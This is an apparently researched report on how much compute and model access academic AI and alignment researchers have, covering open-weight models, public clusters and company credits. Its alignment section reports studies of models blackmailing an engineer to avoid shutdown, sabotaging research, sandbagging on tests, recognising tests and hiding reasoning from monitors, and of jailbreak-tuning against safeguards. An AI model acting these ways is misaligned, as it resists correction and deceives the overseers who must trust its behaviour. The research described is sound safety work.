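Most of the models in these papers had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so a single GPU or a small cluster was probably enough to run them. Nearly 90% of the papers had an academic author, but about half had at least one company author. A university's name on a paper about an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that the work needed only university resources. The sample is skewed towards well-cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract, so it does not show how common each type of work is.

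QLoRA is a well-known example of how much a small amount of hardware can do. Four researchers at the University of Washington introduced it in 2023 as a way to fine-tune large models in little memory. It stores the original weights in rounded form, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The researchers used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary fine-tuning would have taken more than 780 gigabytes. The method let other groups adapt models that had been too big for their machines.

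In 2025 researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Contextual AI published s1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. On competition mathematics, s1 did better than o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months before. The seven GPU-hours do not include pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for, or generating the worked solutions, which came from a Google model. The experiment showed that a capable model needs few examples to learn to reason at length, but it did not show that a university could build such a model from scratch.

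Researchers also cannot answer some questions with open-weight models. Developers often publish the weights without the training data or code, so an outsider can find a strange behaviour in a model but cannot retrain it with one part of the data or code changed to find the cause. Families such as Pythia and OLMo, which come with their training data, allow such experiments, but mostly on models much smaller than those at the frontier.

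What university researchers have to work with also depends on what companies release. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified about 157,000 papers from 2023 to mid-2026 that used language models. In 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on one model family used an open-weight family, and 87% of those that used several included at least one open-weight family. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that open models made up 78% of all the foundation models that scientists adopted, but it also counted models for images and biology. Scientists customised open models more than twice as often as closed ones.

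Among the papers in Dunivin's study that used a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in 2026, while the share of papers using Meta's Llama fell. When so many experiments use one family, a finding about language models may hold only for Qwen, and researchers have to repeat the experiment on other models to find out. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, academics would have to keep studying the ageing versions they had already downloaded or switch to another family that was still being released.

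## Public clusters, company credits and how much of the gap they close

When an experiment is too big for a group's own server, the researcher can apply for time on a publicly funded cluster or for free access from a company. Public schemes usually award time in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour). Four GPUs running continuously supply about 35,000 GPU hours a year.

### NAIRR and ACCESS

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. Universities and government laboratories run most of the machines, largely with federal money, and companies contribute cloud time, software and access to models. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware as of January 2026, including 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation: 608 in the Vista system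 in Texas, 456 in DeltaAI in Illinois and 296 at three other centres.

Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, their project must involve AI, and they must make the results openly available. At least two reviewers read each proposal, which must be less than three pages long. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months. Successful ones wait another one to three weeks for their accounts and must use their computing time within a year. According to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, there is no fixed upper limit on a request. Newcomers can get a small start-up award within two weeks.

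NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). That is about 360 a year. If each had kept its award for a full year and NAIRR had controlled all 1,360 of the newer chips, each would have had just under four. A typical academic already has four GPUs, though usually slower ones. The actual share was smaller because NAIRR gets only part of the time on some machines. Most of DeltaAI's time, for example, goes to projects from another NSF programme, ACCESS, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*.

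In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will coordinate the providers, build a single website for applications, and train and support users. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is now becoming permanent. When NSF published the call for bids in 2025, Congress had yet to authorise a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The $35 million does not pay for new machines, according to a summary of the call in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR has no guarantee of GPUs comparable to its five years of operations funding.

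ACCESS is open to every field of research and likewise leaves owners to run their own machines. Under its published rules, US-based researchers at graduate-student level or above can lead projects, with or without a grant. They receive credits and exchange them for hours on a particular machine, whose owner can refuse if it is too busy. Jetstream2, a research cloud that accepts these credits, lists limits for the three smaller project types of 400,000 credits for Explore, 1.5 million for Discover and 3 million for Accelerate. Applications for these range from an abstract to five pages, and most get an answer within two weeks. Researchers receive half the credits at first and the rest after a progress report. Anyone who needs more must apply for a Maximize award, and a panel considers these applications twice a year. If the panel recommends more time than is available, a formula cuts large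 awards more than small ones.

On DeltaAI, the Discover limit is about 11,250 H100 hours, equivalent to roughly 22,500 hours on the older A100, according to Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*. A group with four A100s would need almost eight months of continuous use to match that. A group with four RTX 3090s, which are less than a quarter as fast as A100s, would need more than two and a half years. Even a modest public award can therefore greatly increase the computing available to a poorly equipped group.

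Most of the computing nevertheless goes to the leading research universities. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, studied ACCESS and its predecessor from 2014 to 2023. R1 universities had 70.8% of the users and 77.3% of the usage. These figures imply that an average R1 user consumed about 40% more than an average user elsewhere:

(77.3 ÷ 70.8) ÷ (22.7 ÷ 29.2) ≈ 1.4

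The concentration thus comes mainly from how many users R1 universities have, and less from how much each user computes. Part of it is expected because these universities employ so many researchers. Usage was far more unequal between individuals. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, about a tenth of the users consumed about 90% of the computing.

It is unclear how many new research groups ACCESS has reached. The ACCESS website reports twice as many projects and lead researchers as under the earlier programme, but White and colleagues found that the number of lead researchers whose groups ran ordinary cluster jobs stayed flat for the decade to 2023, while the groups grew. The increase may have come after 2023, or many of the new projects may run in the cloud or use very little computing time. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and Allen and Taufer ask whether whatever replaces it will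 reach universities with fewer resources.

### Isambard-AI and other public schemes

Britain has put much of its public AI compute into one machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. When it formally launched in July 2025, it had 5,448 H100-generation GPUs, four times as many as were on NAIRR's list six months later. Isambard-AI and Zenith, a cluster at Cambridge, make up the national scheme described in the UK government's *AI Research Resource*.

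A British researcher usually starts with the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU hours within three months. Large projects can apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. These larger awards are for priority areas such as fusion, materials and medical research. The priority areas also include "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", so it is unclear how much time is available for research on AI itself. UKRI, the public body that funds much of British research, also offers another type of award, but releases the full amount only after applicants show that their work runs properly at scale. This prevents waste but can delay the start of a project by a month or more.

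Other countries ration computing time differently. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS, takes back some unused credit when a project on its machine-learning platform falls behind its monthly pace. This discourages hoarding, but it suits steady experimentation better than a student who spends three months preparing one large run. Canada holds a national competition with separate technical and scientific reviews. It then scales down GPU requests, so a successful applicant may get less time than the reviewers thought the project needed (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

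The state of Utah has built a smaller machine for its own researchers, teachers and companies. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a cluster of 264 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The state, the University of Utah, a family foundation and the suppliers HPE and Nvidia are paying for it through a five-year, $50 million partnership. In June 2026 the university expected the cluster to be fully operational that autumn. A few private and state universities had bought clusters of similar size earlier. Klyman and colleagues list 300 H100s for Princeton, 384 for Harvard and 600 for the University of Texas at Austin.

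### What one award can do

The table converts several awards into FLOP at an assumed 40% of a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU. The Explore and Accelerate figures are calculated as if credits bought DeltaAI hours at the rate implied by the Discover limit. The last column compares each award with the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

| Award | GPU hours | Total compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple |
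|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | 3,000 | 4 × 10^21 | 120,000 |
| Isambard-AI Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 35,000 |
| ACCESS Discover | 11,250 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 31,000 |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 22,500 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 15,000 |
| Isambard-AI, smallest large award | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 7,000 |
| Isambard-AI, largest award | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | 250 |

A Discover award would cover one training run of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which Khandelwal and colleagues estimate takes about 6,100 H100 hours, and leave about 5,000 hours for smaller runs. The first half of the credits would not quite cover the Pythia run, so the researcher would have to complete and report on a smaller project first. Either the Gateway or the Discover award would be enough to repeat the original FlashAttention experiments, which took about 430 H100 hours, more than 20 times.

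The largest Isambard-AI award is 1.4 million GPU hours, enough to run 160 GPUs for a year or 320 for six months. About half of that would supply the 10^24 FLOP that Barnett projected for the median innovation of 2028. The same award would also cover about 124 Discover awards, so a government has to choose between a few experiments near the scale of industry and many at the scale of a good university server.

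For some experiments, the size of the machine matters more than the number of hours. The original tests of context parallelism needed the equivalent of about 400 H100s at once. Running them on DeltaAI would take up nearly the whole machine, so all other users would have to wait.

### Public clusters beside company spending

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to about $740 billion, or roughly $84 million an hour.

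Amazon's prices can be used to compare public compute with the four companies' spending. Its five-year price of about $650,000 for eight A100s comes to $1.86 per GPU hour, and Illinois Computes counts an H100 hour as two A100 hours. At these rates, a full Discover award would cost about $42,000, which the four companies spend in about two seconds. A year on all of DeltaAI's 456 GPUs would cost about $15 million, which they spend in less than 11 minutes.

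These comparisons greatly exaggerate the gap in research compute. Companies use much of their equipment to answer customers' questions, choose advertisements or run other firms' software, and universities rent some of it through the cloud. The companies' totals also include buildings and power equipment that last for decades, and Amazon's includes warehouses, while the DeltaAI figure is one year's rent. Companies also divide their research compute among many teams, and the largest training runs take a big share.

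Even so, the research gap must be very large. If only 1% of the $740 billion went to research, that $7.4 billion would rent about 500 clusters like DeltaAI for a year. No one has published the actual percentage. The amount available to each researcher would be a better measure, but companies do not publish that either.

### Free seats and credits from AI companies

AI companies offer academics several kinds of free or discounted access. A seat is an account that lets one person use a finished model. API credits pay for queries that a researcher's own program sends to the model, and cloud credits pay for rented computers. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) notes that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. OpenAI also has programmes for seats and credits.

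Seats and API credits can save a lot of time, especially when a model writes code or runs analyses, but they do little for researchers who need a model's weights. Cloud credits are more flexible but often small. In 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, capped student awards at $5,000 and set no cap for faculty, and the credits expired after a year. At the reserved price above, $5,000 would buy about 2,700 A100 hours, or nearly four months on one GPU, but the credits applied only to other ways of renting, most of which were more expensive or less reliable.

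Lavinda looked at what happens between an award and the start of research. Of 15 access programmes, ten had public terms and met the study's other criteria as of September 19, 2026. AI companies ran six of the ten, universities or a group of universities ran three, and the remaining one was NAIRR. Each programme's documents were coded in two separate passes with the help of AI models.

Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. Six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what they achieved. Depending on which of the two AI-assisted passes is used, between five and seven did not say who was responsible for how recipients used the access. Both passes turned up only three hidden requirements for universities, though Lavinda had expected many. The figures for duration and outcomes are the most reliable, because the totals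 were the same in both passes. There was much less agreement on whether a recipient could start work without further permission from the university. Both passes might also contain the same mistakes.

It is impossible to say how much these programmes help because outcome figures are missing. A company can announce 10,000 seats even if many recipients never log in. Lavinda suggests that providers publish the share of awards that recipients use and how long recipients take to start using them.

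The second part of the study follows a single case, Lavinda's own. A company had awarded a 25-seat workspace for a team that included supervised students. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring even a free AI product. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace only with public or unrestricted information and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, the university had not made a decision, requested documents or named anyone responsible.

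One case is not enough to tell how often this happens. Eighteen days is not very long for a university to review a contract, and the university may have been working on the request without telling the applicant. But as this case shows, a provider can count an award as a success while the team is still waiting to use it. Such delays probably affect small universities more, because large ones are more likely to have a contract with the company already.

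### The case for public compute and its limits

Supporters of public compute argue that it lets more people and regions take part in AI research. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025) makes this case and warns that a few companies will otherwise control the resources. Public programs can also require open results, as NAIRR does, and support research that has no commercial value.

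The economic evidence is encouraging but indirect. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation that put the benefits of British public supercomputers at 6.5 to 19.5 times their cost. Those machines serve many sciences, so the result is weak evidence of what another thousand GPUs would do for AI research. *FAIR-Compute* also cautions that evaluations use inconsistent methods.

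No public award in the table is large enough to train a frontier model, and even all of Isambard-AI would need about seven years to match Grok 4's training compute. But few academics want to train a frontier model, and most of the experiments they have had to give up are probably far smaller. Public clusters can close much of the gap for those experiments if researchers can get enough time on them.

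Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven British organisations that run or fund research computing and concluded that manual review of applications, not hardware, limits how far the system can grow. A round of reviews could take 60 to 100 hours of work, and researchers at some facilities waited months for a decision. But the interviewees see only the applications that arrive, not the projects that researchers never propose because they expect to get too little computing time. Faster review would also do little where the machines are already full.

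It is uncertain how fully public clusters are used. Most record the hours users reserve rather than the useful work the chips do. Users tend to reserve more time than they need, because the system stops a job that runs over its limit. With better records, operators might therefore free some capacity without buying more GPUs. Zachariadis and colleagues asked several facilities for job records to study this, but none could release them in time.

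Public machines age as quickly as university ones. The main federally supported systems on NAIRR's January 2026 list had about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs. Around 60% were older than the H100 generation, including 472 V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Old GPUs are still good for teaching and small experiments, but a government would have to replace machines regularly to keep up, and an operations budget like NAIRR's does not cover that.

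Chips are only part of the cost. Utah's $50 million comes to about $190,000 per GPU, roughly six times what each H100 cost in an eight-GPU server in 2024. The total presumably includes storage, networks, power and staff, and perhaps donated services. DiRAC, a British facility for physicists and astronomers, spends about £2 million of its £5.5 million annual operating budget on electricity.

Researchers who receive GPU hours may still lack an engineer to help use them. Both the Gateway route and the UK government's 2026 call for large projects provide computing time but no money. Zachariadis and colleagues found that early-career researchers without experienced local support, and people in fields new to large-scale computing, had the most difficulty. According to the UK government, applicants to one early call for Isambard-AI were asked to show that a lack of compute, rather than expertise,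 limited their progress. This is a sensible way to find people who can use a large machine immediately, but it favours those who have already had access to one. NAIRR's operations centre could help more with this problem than its lack of new chips suggests, if it employs people who can fix users' code as well as answer questions about accounts.

Public schemes still depend on companies. Nvidia supplied most of the GPUs on NAIRR's list and is a partner in the British and Utah schemes. NAIRR also offers several unusual chips from smaller manufacturers, but researchers often have to adapt their software to use them. Company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, although applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask that these representatives not see their proposals.

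Donated computing time is the least secure part. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park promised NAIRR a million H100 hours, equivalent to running 114 of these GPUs for a year. But by January 2026, NAIRR had listed the offers from Amazon's and Google's clouds and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "on pause". A university that owns its cluster can keep running it when a supplier's plans change, though it may have to buy its next cluster from the same few suppliers.

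## What academic alignment researchers need and what they can get

Academic alignment researchers can apply for the same clusters and credits as other AI researchers, but computing time solves only some of their problems. A theorist may need no GPUs. Someone studying why a company's newest model deceives its users needs the company's permission.

| Kind of research | Main requirement | Can a university group do it? |
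|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical skill and perhaps a small model | Yes |
| Testing models through a paid interface | Money for queries | Yes, once a company has released the model |
| Studying the internals of open-weight models | Enough GPU memory to hold the model | Yes, except for the largest models |
| Training small models with deliberate flaws | A few GPUs and many trial runs | Yes |
| Changing a frontier model's training or reading its internals | Private weights, training data and software | Only with the company's permission |

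### What a university group can do on its own

Theorists try to work out how a model will behave without having to run every test. *piramid progress and plans* describes a theory that predicts which test questions a simplified neural network will tend to get right or wrong together. Only the last layer of this network learns. The researchers want to extend the theory to networks that learn in the ordinary way, and to follow how the errors change during training. They also plan to build a counterpart to a real model, such as GPT-2 small, that is as complex but easier to analyse mathematically. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights and takes up about 250 megabytes, so it runs on a laptop. The main doubt is whether a theory that fits such a small model would also hold for a model thousands of times larger.

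Researchers can test a company's model through its paid interface without GPUs of their own. For example, a January 2026 study listed in *All Publications* by the nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could talk people into believing conspiracy theories. The model strengthened such beliefs as effectively as it weakened them, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this.

The queries for this kind of study are cheap. By the prices in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 short conversations, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

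10,000 × (2,000 × $4 + 1,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $280

Tests of AI agents cost more, because the program sends the model a growing record of the task at every step. If each run used a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output, 1,000 runs would cost about $5,000 before any discount for repeated input. An ordinary grant could pay for that. But the researcher sees only what the model writes, and if the company retires the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

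Researchers can also record an open-weight model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, so the description has to contain much of the same information. Training doesn't directly reward clear or true descriptions, but the team found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

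The whole team worked at Anthropic, but it released its code and several trained translators for popular open-weight models. To use one on a model with 7 billion weights, a researcher has to hold the model and the copy that writes the descriptions in GPU memory. At 2 bytes per weight, the two take 28 gigabytes, which fits on two RTX 3090s. Training a new translator also requires the second copy and a lot of extra memory. A 70-billion-weight model and its two copies alone would take 420 gigabytes, or most of the memory on a server with eight H100s.

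Outsiders can also modify an open-weight model to test whether its safeguards still work. *All Publications* includes a February 2026 study that tested 21 models against nine types of attack, with many settings for each. The most severe was generally jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts designed to get around its safeguards. One such attack takes little compute, but testing nine attacks on 21 models involves up to 189 combinations, even before varying the settings. A group with four GPUs could more easily contribute to such a survey than run all of it.

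Other researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and test whether someone else can find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also on FAR.AI's list, did this with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared the models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and which were simply weak. The second team could not reliably do so from the models' outputs or with simple methods of reading their internals. Further training, however, reliably restored the hidden performance.

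A university group can afford experiments like this one because researchers can add the flaw by fine-tuning, and QLoRA lets them do that on a single GPU even for fairly large models. The method that worked is harder to use for checking closed models, because it requires training the model, and companies let outsiders do that only in limited ways, if at all.

### Where access matters more than compute

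In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

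The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which it faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such transcripts, it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced a difficult choice and the model gave thoughtful advice. None of them presented the model itself with a temptation. Training on them also gave better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour than training on the 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass three tests.

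The final training runs probably took little compute by the standards of a frontier company. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude Sonnet 4, but for an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, the advice dataset would require

6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP

Running at 40% of their top speed, eight H100s could do this in about three minutes, and the 85 million tokens would take about an hour and a half. The real project took far more computing time because the team tried many datasets, used Claude to write and revise them, and tested whether the improvement lasted through later stages of training. Still, many universities could pay for a good part of such a project.

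They could not have done it on Claude, because they lacked the weights of Claude Sonnet 4 and of the base model (the model after pre-training), and they did not know what was in Anthropic's training data. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of the problem to a gap in that data. Almost all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests gave the model control of tools such as an email account. An outsider might have guessed this but could not have checked it. Kutasov and colleagues could also use their findings immediately, and Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

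University researchers could still test whether the result holds for other models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' base models may respond differently, and they call for replication elsewhere. A related Anthropic study, described on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, makes this easier. It covers Model Spec Midtraining, a method that teaches a model the contents of a written guide to its behaviour before the usual alignment training. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *Teaching Claude Why* says the company tried the method on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights, gave them simple made-up values and released the results. A university server can handle models of that size.

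Universities can't read a closed model's internals no matter how many GPUs they have, and reading internals is becoming more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team explains why it has turned from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work to research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who have only the text will therefore tend to learn less from it with each new generation.

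Outside researchers may also mistake a model that recognises tests for one that behaves well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this. An outsider running the same tests through the paid interface would have seen only good behaviour.

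Company researchers cannot settle every such question either. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. But the tools give these researchers a second source of evidence, and more people could check it for mistakes if outsiders had it too.

Anthropic has begun to give a few outsiders such access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive proposes that AI companies bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and writes that Anthropic already works with some. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, their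 job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

That access is much broader than what a paid interface offers, but it is designed for inspection. A professor would usually want to choose the question, spend a year or two on it and publish the results, whatever they were. A company could grant similar access on those terms, though it would have to trust more people with its secrets.

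### How far open-weight models lag

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed models, so they study open-weight ones, and the value of this work depends partly on how similar the two are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them using an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted how many days earlier it had appeared.

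On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. That put it 93 days behind the closed models, since Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached that score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate by Mozilla. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly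 higher than Claude Fable 5.1 in October on another index from the same testing company.

For most university groups the practical lag is longer, because they cannot load the best open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Shen (2026), *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Even rounded to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual 2 bytes per weight, they would need 70. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, according to its label in Raschka's model gallery. With its weights rounded to half a byte, it would just fit on eight H100s, with little memory left for experiments.

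An equal score also doesn't make two models equivalent for alignment research. A group that studies Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, but different people trained it on different data and with different ideas of how it should behave. What the group learns about how a model of that ability can hide its reasoning may apply to Claude, but its work probably won't show how Claude's training affected Claude.

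Raschka also leaves unreleased models out of the comparison, noting that they may have reached these scores earlier. The difference between released and private models became more important in November 2026. Amodei wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it ran more tests.

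Anthropic separately delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay does not affect the models customers already use, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. University researchers can therefore still test the current Claude models. But while general release is paused, they can't test the newer ones, in which new kinds of misbehaviour would presumably appear first. Amodei gave no end date for the pause.

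The pause could also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. If no company released a better closed model for six months while open-weight models continued to improve, the lag in Raschka's comparison could fall to zero, even if the companies' unreleased models had improved just as fast. Holding back a model that criminals could misuse is a reasonable precaution, but it delays independent researchers from studying it, unless the company makes an exception for alignment researchers.

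### Who produces alignment research

In AI as a whole, nearly all the competition is between universities and companies. Alignment research has a third large group, nonprofits and small research organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for studying models' internals, lists authors from all three groups. Of the first 25, seven gave a university as their affiliation, five worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and 13 came from nonprofits, start-ups and other small groups.

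Six of those 13 worked at Apollo Research, the organisation of the two lead authors. Excluding them, universities and small organisations had seven authors each. This is only one agenda in one branch of the field, but it suggests that universities supply a substantial minority of the people who shape that branch.

Few counts break down the whole field by type of employer, and the partial ones are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment and 35 on interpretability in December 2026. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind. The two lists cover different periods, and a post can be a short note or the result of a year's work, so these counts don't show which company produced more or what share of the field's work either one produced.

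Headcounts are somewhat more useful. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits work on taking neural networks apart to find out how they function. Rojas reports that in November 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects. A single company could therefore reassign about as many people in one decision as the low estimate for that entire branch of research. Probably few of the reassigned employees had specialised in alignment before, so the company's alignment research output may not grow in proportion.

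Companies can also put many people on one project. The paper on translating activations has 20 authors, all from Anthropic. A professor with four or five doctoral students, who each need their own thesis, would find it hard to run a project like that even with the same GPUs and models.

Governments play a smaller but distinctive role. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' models and does its own research. Lindsey mentions that Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate an incident during one of the institute's tests of a Claude model. The institute can get access that a university cannot, because companies have reasons to cooperate with a government that might regulate them.

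### Money and computing time for outside researchers

The UK AI Security Institute also funds alignment research by outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

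If those 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, they would average £450,000. The true average is lower because the institute planned another round. A server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, or around two-fifths of £450,000, so most groups would do better to spend the money on people and apply for computing time separately. If an H100 cost about $3.70 an hour to rent, the AWS credits would pay for roughly 1.8 million GPU-hours, enough to give each project between three and four GPUs for a year.

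The National Deep Inference Fabric keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs, so researchers don't have to load them themselves. A researcher sends a short program over the internet to read or change a model's activations, and the service runs it and returns the results. The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project in 2024. David Bau, who co-wrote the interpretability agenda, leads it.

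Research groups can save a lot of hardware by sharing one running copy of a model. A group that kept Kimi K3 loaded on 18 H100s for a year would use about 158,000 GPU hours, equivalent to 14 full Discover awards on DeltaAI, although the chips would be idle most of the time. If 50 groups used the same copy, each would need only a small fraction of that. The service cannot host Claude or GPT-6 this way because their developers do not release the weights.

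Private donors and companies have also run funds. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over the following months. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to support its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team five months later. A university group that plans a five-year project around a company's priorities risks those priorities changing before the project ends.

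Several of the funders also build the models the researchers will criticise. Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor who has ruled out working for a big technology company, told Tiku that it is hard to do AI research "without ever touching something that's questionable". The Alignment Project is roughly the kind of third party through which Casper would accept company money, because the government institute runs it. However, the researchers may still hope for a job at one of the companies later.

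### Academics who joined company safety teams

For some alignment researchers, a company job is the only way to do the work they want. Anca Dragan said she moved from Berkeley to Google DeepMind for data, compute and a budget, according to 爱范儿. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, came to Anthropic from New York University, where even a larger cluster would not have let him change how the company trains Claude.

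This makes alignment different from most cases in which pay and compute are hard to separate. A university could in principle keep a researcher who wanted to train medium-sized models by buying enough GPUs, but no salary or hardware would keep one who wanted to experiment on Claude or Gemini unless the company also gave outsiders access. Pay may have mattered too, but Dragan's explanation describes a real obstacle that a higher university salary would not have removed.

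The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI's safety division is harder to explain, because Tiku reports no reason from Tsimerman himself. A shortage of GPUs is unlikely to be the reason, since a mathematician can work on alignment theory with little or no compute. His reasons might include access to unreleased models that are good at mathematics, better pay, colleagues who know how the models behave, or a belief that the work is urgent.

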